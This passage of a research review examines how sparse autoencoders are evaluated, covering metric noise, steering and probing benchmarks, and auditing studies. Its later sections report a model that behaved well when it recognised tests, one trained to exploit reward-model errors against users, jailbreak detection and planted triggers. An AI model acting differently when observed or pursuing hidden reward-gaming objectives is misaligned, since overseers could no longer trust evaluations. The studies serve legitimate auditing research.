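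Chanin evaluated one trained SAE five times, changing only the random seed. If a single score has standard deviation s, the difference between two scores has standard deviation √2·s. Five runs give only a rough estimate of s, so Chanin multiplied √2·s by 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 for 95% confidence. With one run each, two SAEs must therefore differ by about 3.93s for the difference to be reliable.

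| Metric | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 datasets, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Probing on 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Default probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Default probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

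For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score itself. A gap of 0.03 on single-latent probing, like the one Korznikov and colleagues reported, would also be too small to trust from one run of each SAE.

A metric can be consistently wrong, so Chanin also checked the scores against known features. This experiment used 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench, with five designs at seven levels of sparsity. It also included a perfect SAE, whose latents were the 4,096 most common true features with their exact activations.

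The perfect SAE scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones. SCR's rank correlation with true quality, measured by MCC, was +0.65 when the tester removed 10 latents but −0.64 with 500 removed, which means better SAEs tended to get worse scores at the larger setting. TPP's correlation was −0.03 with 10 latents removed, no better than chance.

Sparse probing did much better. With 16 latents, its correlation with MCC was between +0.49 and +0.87 for concepts that involved features the SAE had room to represent. But nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on single features, even though their MCC values ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so probing could not distinguish the good SAEs from the mediocre ones. Chanin could not run this check on automated interpretability, which needs real text, or on RAVEL, which needs a real language model.

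For the third test, Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and evaluated them at several points during training. Most metrics rose, as one would hope, but TPP fell for all four SAEs when 50 or more latents were removed, and SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs even when only the standard 10 were removed. Training could improve reconstruction while spreading concepts over more latents, so a falling score doesn't prove that a metric is wrong. But together with the results on known features, the falling scores make a strong case against SCR and TPP, and Chanin advises researchers not to use them.

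### Telling close variants apart

Chanin then compared four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, with three training runs each, that differed only in the number of nested sizes used in each training step. For each of 34 scores, Chanin split the variation into differences between variants, between training runs of the same variant, and between checkpoints of the same run. Differences between variants accounted for more than 20% of the variation in only seven scores, a share that noise alone would exceed less than once in a thousand trials.

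Four of those seven were basic measurements: reconstruction error, explained variance, the cosine between the original and the reconstruction, and the share of latents that ever activate. The other three were RAVEL's overall score and probing on 113 datasets with one latent and with five. On nine of the 34 scores (26%), each training run produced a different winner, though Chanin notes that picking winners at random would produce this result 38% of the time.

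The metrics also gave different rankings of close variants. The average rank correlation between metrics was 0.44 on the four very different SAEs from the training test, but 0.08 on the four Matryoshka variants, so the ranking on one metric was almost useless for predicting the ranking on another. Rankings of four SAEs are crude, and the variants may have been about equally good, in which case we would expect no consistent ranking. But a researcher who ran each metric once would still have seen one variant score highest, often because of noise.

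The audit weakens the case for Matryoshka, because two of its five wins on SAEBench are on SCR and TPP. Shi and colleagues note that Matryoshka still leads on absorption, which Chanin did not test, and on a disentanglement score that passed the audit. They recommend keeping the individual measurements and their uncertainty without treating the whole SAEBench ranking as validated.

### Why probing on 113 datasets did best

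The most reliable metric in the audit was the newer version of sparse probing, which Kantamneni and colleagues developed and SAEBench added after its publication. It trains classifiers on 113 datasets instead of five. Apart from the basic measurements, it was the best at separating the four very different SAEs. Their scores on it varied five to seven times as much as a single SAE's score varied from one checkpoint to the next. That ratio was between about three and four for default probing and 1.8 for automated interpretability.

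More datasets help because errors on individual datasets partly cancel out in the average. The default version splits its five datasets into 35 yes-or-no tasks, according to *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026). If the errors were independent, going from 35 tasks to 113 would divide the noise by √(113/35), or about 1.8. With five latents, the smallest reliable difference fell from 0.012 to 0.008, roughly as expected. With one latent, it fell from 0.035 to 0.004, a factor of almost nine, so the number of tasks can't be the only reason.

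Chanin also credits the newer version's use of cross-validation to train its classifiers. Cross-validation tries several strengths of regularisation and keeps the one that works best on held-out data, so the result depends less on one arbitrary setting. The audit did not test the two changes separately, so we can't tell from it how much each contributed. More varied datasets also cover more of an SAE's latents. Karvonen and colleagues had acknowledged limited coverage as a weakness.

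Like default probing, however, the newer version can't distinguish the trained SAE from the one with a shuffled decoder. Both scored 0.881. Researchers can use it to compare encoders, but they need RAVEL or another intervention to find out whether the latents' directions do anything useful in the model.

### CE-Bench and later repairs

Before the audit, Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025), in *CE-Bench*, had tried to remove the language model that judges interpretability, because its answers can vary and carry biases. They used GPT-4.1 to write 5,000 pairs of stories that describe a subject in opposite ways, such as an immensely powerful computer and a useless device. The benchmark averages each latent's activation over each story, giving two lists V₁ and V₂, and then takes the largest difference after rescaling:

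C = max |V₁ − V₂|

A similar score, I, measures how far the latents' response to a subject is from their average response to all subjects. The final score is C + I − 0.25·S, where S measures the SAE's sparsity.

On 48 SAEs, CE-Bench had a rank correlation of 0.71 with SAEBench's automated interpretability. Gulko and colleagues chose the factor 0.25 because it gave the best agreement on those same SAEs, so 0.71 is probably too high. Without the sparsity term, the correlation was 0.55. They left out Matryoshka SAEs because they had no SAEBench interpretability scores for them. CE-Bench gives the same result every time, which is useful during development, but C depends on a single latent for each pair of stories. CE-Bench also uses only the encoder's output, so it would miss a shuffled decoder too.

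Automated interpretability scores may be less comparable between papers than Chanin's repeated runs suggest. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) finds that choices in the scoring pipeline account for most of the variation in these scores, and papers make different choices. For example, Chanin used OpenAI models, while *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) used Qwen3-32B both to describe the latents and to judge the descriptions.

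Other researchers have proposed tests of properties that SAEBench does not measure. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) checks whether a latent stays active when someone rewrites a sentence without changing its meaning. In TopK SAEs, latents that looked interpretable often failed this test, especially rare ones. A latent just above TopK's cut-off for one wording can fall just below it for another. The paper proposes a training method that makes the ranking of latents more stable when a sentence is paraphrased, and recommends reporting reliability alongside reconstruction.

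Chanin cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds share only about 30% of their features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that good scores on functional tests do not guarantee that the same features will appear in another training run. But it also cites a finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that the unstable features contribute little to reconstruction or prediction and lie within small groups of directions that do reappear. If so, the 30% figure understates how consistent SAEs are.

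*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) tests whether each metric for image SAEs can distinguish trained SAEs from an untrained one and from random activations. Its benchmark also includes altered versions of photographs of birds and everyday scenes, so researchers can check whether the latents matched to a concept respond when that concept changes.

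There are few signs yet of a wider change in practice. In August 2026, *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* still used SCR and TPP, three months after Chanin advised against them. In November, *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* used the default 35 probing tasks. In October, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* followed better practice by reporting RAVEL and the 113-dataset version of probing over five training runs. For one of its SAEs, single-latent accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.004 between training runs, compared with 0.001 when Chanin repeated the evaluation on a single SAE. The SAEs were different, but the gap suggests that researchers who repeat only the evaluation will underestimate how much their results could vary.

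## Do these methods beat simpler tools on practical tasks?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can do well on most of SAEBench and still be of little practical use. A more direct test is to compare a method with the simplest tool that does the same job, on a task people want done. For example, to make a language model write about the Golden Gate Bridge, a researcher can amplify the SAE latent for the bridge or simply ask the model to do it. Judging which works better doesn't require knowing the model's true features. In the main comparisons since 2025, simpler tools have usually won when people could say in advance what they were looking for, though the case for SAEs is stronger when they can't.

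### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on two tasks: concept detection, which means recognising whether a text contains a concept, and steering, which means making a language model work the concept into an answer without ruining the answer. Wu and colleagues tested two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and took 500 concepts per layer from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope's latents. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 training texts that contained it, and the Gemma model generated 72 ordinary answers for contrast. The test texts included harder cases, in which a related word appeared with a different meaning.

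Difference in means is the simplest of the methods that use the model's internals. It takes the average activation over the texts with the concept and subtracts the average over the texts without it:

w = average of h⁺ − average of h⁻

The dot product h·w detects the concept by measuring how far a text's activations h point along w. Adding a multiple of w to the model's activations, giving h + αw, steers the model. An SAE latent also supplies directions for detection and steering, but training an SAE requires no labeled texts.

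For steering, a language model gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and being fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean, 3/(1/c + 1/i + 1/f). An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall. An answer that scores 0 on any of the three gets 0 overall, so a model gets no credit for just repeating "bridge, bridge, bridge".

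The table shows averages over the two models and their layers. The detection score is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a few added weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
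| SAE, latent chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 0.426 | – |

Prompting steered the models best. On the larger model it scored about 1.07, while the SAEs scored 0.19 at one layer and 0.14 at the other. The best method that worked on activations was ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues proposed themselves. It learns one direction from labelled texts and uses it both to detect a concept and to steer.

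A classifier that only counted words, without using Gemma, easily beat the SAE at detecting concepts. Some of its success comes from the test, because language models told to write about a concept tend to use telltale words. Integrated gradients did worse than guessing, although it did very well in circuit research.

The SAE's detection score was poor largely because of the latents' descriptions. When Wu and colleagues instead used the labelled texts to pick the best latent for each concept, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve. The linear probe also had one of the best detection scores and nearly the worst steering score, so a direction that detects a concept well can evidently be poor for steering.

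### Did AxBench use the wrong latents?

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argued that some latents mainly respond to the model's input, others mainly affect its output, and few do both. In one example, strongly amplifying a latent that was active on the word "primary" made the model repeat "school", as if it had just read "primary". Amplifying a latent with a strong effect on words about hair produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

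They therefore tested each latent before using it. They amplified it while the model read a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and checked whether the words associated with the latent became more likely. On AxBench with the larger Gemma model, keeping only the latents that did best on this check raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at the other. LoRA had scored 0.602 and 0.580 at the same layers.

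Arad and colleagues report that selecting latents improves scores two- to threefold, but they measure this against the SAE scores that Wu and colleagues reported. Arad and colleagues' own SAEs beat those scores even without selection, and selection added a further 86% at one layer and 21% at the other. The higher averages also seem to cover only the concepts whose latents passed the check, while the other methods were tested on all 500.

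Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, blamed the latents' descriptions. They instead matched latents to the tags that people put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches that passed their checks. They also tuned the steering strength for each latent. With tags from several of the forums, SAEs then steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. This shows that an SAE can steer well towards concepts it represents well, but those may not be the concepts users want. The procedure also needs labelled posts, and not needing labels was the SAE's main advantage over difference in means.

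SAEs did not match prompting in either rebuttal. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that prompting may seem an unfair comparison, since developers train models to follow instructions. That is a fair scientific objection, but this training is also a good reason for a user to write a prompt. Researchers are still working on how to choose latents. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that picking those with the highest statistical scores is not the best rule, and suggests including similar latents that the rule misses.

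### Probing with scarce or faulty data

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, chose a job on which they expected SAEs to help. An ordinary probe uses thousands of raw activations, so with poor training data it can easily pick up accidental patterns. A probe restricted to a few meaningful latents might avoid this. They collected the 113 yes-or-no datasets that SAEBench later adopted, on questions such as whether a headline made the front page, and made the job harder in four ways:

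- They cut the training data to as few as two examples.
- They made one answer much rarer than the other.
- They flipped up to half of the training labels.
- They changed the test texts, for example by translating them.

The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two answers. The baselines were logistic regression on the raw activations and four other standard classifiers.

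Kantamneni and colleagues used validation data to pick the best classifier for each dataset, then measured only that one on the test data. Choosing the best of many SAE probes by their test results would have inflated the score, as a similar practice did in metric learning. They ran the procedure with and without SAE probes among the options. Under normal conditions, an SAE probe was picked on 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE probes slightly lowered average performance.

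Kantamneni and colleagues found that adding sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes to a set of simpler methods brought no meaningful gain when examples were scarce or one label was rare. They also tested cases where some training labels were flipped or the test texts differed from the training texts. Validation data would have been a misleading guide to the best method in these cases, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe did no better with flipped labels and often did worse on the changed texts. For example, a latent for "living room" identified English texts containing the phrase almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 where guessing scores 0.5. It scored only 0.64 on French translations because it did not respond to the French phrase.

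In 2024, Bricken and colleagues reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used latents from every word of a text, not just the last. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, the share of datasets where SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they also gave the probes on raw activations a good way to use every word. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes a recurring pattern in which promising results for SAEs disappeared once the researchers found a strong alternative. Metric learning had the same problem when papers copied poor scores for the contrastive loss.

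Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant. The researchers acknowledge that even a perfect list of a model's features might help only a little with probing, so the results are weaker evidence about whether SAEs find real features.

### Google DeepMind changes its priorities

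Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested SAEs on a task that matters for safety, recognising when a user wants help with something harmful. They trained classifiers on about 4,000 prompts, some with jailbreaks (wording designed to get past a model's refusals), and tested them on different datasets with jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

A linear probe was nearly perfect even on the new jailbreaks. No single SAE latent could fit the training prompts, and although about 20 together could, they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse on the SAE's reconstruction than on the original activations, so the SAE had probably discarded some of the information the task required.

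The SAEs did help clean the data. They quickly revealed formatting differences between harmful and harmless prompts, such as brackets at the end, that a probe could have used as a shortcut. The team removed these differences before the comparison, so the linear probe may have benefited from the SAEs too.

In March 2025 the DeepMind team announced that it was making basic SAE research a lower priority. Smith and colleagues wrote that their own results would not have been enough to justify this, and also cited Wu and colleagues on steering, Kantamneni and colleagues on probing, and Farrell and colleagues on removing dangerous knowledge from a model. These studies were not fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both the DeepMind study and the one by Kantamneni and colleagues. Still, comparisons with simple tools helped to change what a leading laboratory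 worked on, whereas there is little sign that tests of saliency maps changed what applied researchers used.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, advises researchers to pick a practical goal, find a task on current models that tracks progress towards it, and try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering, probes and reading a model's written reasoning. It recommends designing something new only when these fail. The team regretted having spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, because it could not tell how much a smaller error mattered. It had learned far more from practical tasks.

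Tasks can also mislead, as in the post's example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, which could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss real deception. Others objected to the whole approach. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader argued that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of theirs. Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to improving a metric. The DeepMind post allows curiosity-driven work, but recommends setting a time limit and then checking the results on a task. The team aims for two weeks, though it accepts that the ideal time will vary between researchers. Two weeks seems very short for basic science, so the objection still has some force.

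Google DeepMind also kept supplying SAEs. On 19 December 2025, it released Gemma Scope 2, a collection for every size of Gemma 3 from 270 million to 27 billion parameters (Google DeepMind, 2025). This required storing about 110 petabytes of data. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* repeats that basic research on SAEs has a lower priority, but a laboratory can stop trying to improve a tool and still provide it to people who find it useful.

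Anthropic used an even simpler tool in a safety audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Google DeepMind, the tests found a misalignment rate of 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the best direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. The DeepMind team warns that side effects are hard to rule out in such experiments, so the intervention itself could have caused some of the 8%.

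At both companies, SAEs became less favored because of how they performed on particular tasks, not because of their scores on benchmarks such as SAEBench. These accounts are weak evidence of what the laboratories use in late 2026, because they date from 2025 and describe one team's advice and one audit.

### Finding something nobody has labelled

Difference in means and probes need labelled examples, so researchers must already know what to look for. With an SAE, they can find possibilities that nobody had thought of. Despite its disappointment, the DeepMind team still calls SAEs a powerful tool for this kind of discovery, citing, for example, the finding that language models have internal representations of whether they know facts about a person or thing.

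Kantamneni and colleagues found some support for this defence. One latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, but it was often active on sentences that a well-known grammar dataset labelled as correct. Many of those labels turned out to be wrong. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, they disagreed with 25% of the labels. Another latent helped show that the AI texts in a dataset of human and AI writing ended with a full stop more often than the human texts.

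Logistic regression on the raw activations could expose both problems too, but the researchers had already found them with the SAE, which made them easier to find again. The grammar latent also did better than logistic regression on the sentences with wrong labels.

Discovery is easier to test if researchers hide something in a model and other people try to find it. In 2023, Casper and colleagues planted 12 triggers in an image network, including small patches, visual styles and everyday objects, each of which made the network give a chosen wrong answer. They then tried 16 attribution methods on images that contained a trigger, and the methods often failed to point to it. A more basic limitation is that attribution needs an image with the trigger, and an auditor who has one is already close to finding the problem. Casper and colleagues therefore also tested seven methods that generate images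 to reveal what a network responds to.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues set up a similar game with a language model. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a program that scores answers. Marks and colleagues taught their model about supposed errors that lead reward models to overrate certain answers, and trained it to give those answers even when they were worse for the user. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing about this objective.

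Three of the four teams found the model's objective. They had the model's weights and training data, and used methods including SAEs, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only query the model and didn't find the objective. SAEs clearly helped, but the successful teams used several tools at once, so we can't tell from the game whether they needed SAEs. When auditors have the training data, searching it is a simpler method that any new tool should have to beat.

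### How much depends on the training?

A model organism is a model with a deliberately planted trait. Tests with model organisms are informative only if a planted trait is about as hard to find as one that arose by accident. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) checked whether the way the trait was planted affects the result. They gave small language models (about a billion parameters) one of three harmless traits: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions.

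Szablewski and colleagues used seven training methods. In six, they took a finished model and trained it further on example conversations, on documents that conveyed the trait, or on pairs of better and worse answers, each with or without unrelated text mixed in. In the seventh, they altered part of the data that the model's developers had used in its original training, which is closer to how an accidental trait might arise. These methods produced 61 models. They also trained 96 "students", which learned a trait only from the answers of another model that had it.

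A strong trait should be easier to find than a weak one, so the researchers tuned the training until the models with each trait showed it about equally often. They also had a language model try to guess the trait from ordinary answers. It could do this for some of the submarine models, so they left that group out of the main results, since there is no need to look inside a model when reading its answers is enough.

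They then tested four methods, including activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The table shows how often an investigator, also a language model, identified the right trait using the oracles.

| Models | Success with oracles |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Directly trained, with the original training data altered | 10.8% |
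| All students | 16.3% |
| Students of models trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Students of models trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of models given extra training on answer pairs | 6.0% |
| Students of models with altered original training data | 4.8% |

The same method can look fairly good or nearly useless depending on how someone planted the trait. Szablewski and colleagues suggest this may be because the extra training data has an unnatural style and leaves obvious traces in the activations. A student trained on another model's normal answers would not pick up that style.

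The rankings were also unstable. A training method that made one trait easy to find could make another hard to find, and some rankings changed when the researchers used a different base model. Mixing in unrelated text lowered the oracles' success in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Shuffling the order of the training data had little effect, so the large differences are unlikely to be just noise, though the researchers checked this only for the cake trait.

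Szablewski and colleagues generally got their strongest results by comparing a model with a version without the trait, which auditors of real models often don't have. They also tried SAEs but got so little usable signal that they left them out of the main results.

These were very small models with harmless traits, so the percentages may not apply to a large model that hides something serious. The variation is still a good reason not to generalise from one model organism, including the one in the auditing game. Szablewski and colleagues advise benchmark developers to plant each trait in several ways, include students, and report how strongly each model shows the trait. The earlier AuditBench collection varied the training but did not explicitly match the models on trait strength.

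### A contest on olympiad problems

Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, proposed a shared test that uses much more capable models and needs no planted trait. AIMO, the AI Mathematical Olympiad, is a contest in which AI systems solve olympiad-level problems. Entrants in the new challenge get a problem, a model that solved it, and a type of change to the problem, such as different side lengths for a triangle. They must predict whether the model will still be right after the change. The organisers can check each prediction by running the model on many altered versions, so there is a correct answer even though nobody knows how the model reasons.

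The design also allows a direct comparison with simpler tools, because entrants may use token probabilities and other outputs as well as activations. Štefánik and colleagues tried two simple classifiers on a sample of the data with one 8-billion-parameter model. A probe on the model's activations was right 58% of the time, and a classifier based on the model's confidence while it wrote out its reasoning was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The margins of error were wide, but a probe on activations clearly has no automatic advantage here.

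The organisers planned to take entries from August 2026, publish the final leaderboard on 1 December and hold a workshop on 11 or 12 December. They hoped for 20 to 40 good entries, several times as many as the 2025 circuit contest attracted. Small differences between entries will be hard to interpret because the hidden test has only about 240 cases, which gives a score near 70% a margin of error of about six percentage points. The true margin is probably larger, since the cases come from only 30 problems.
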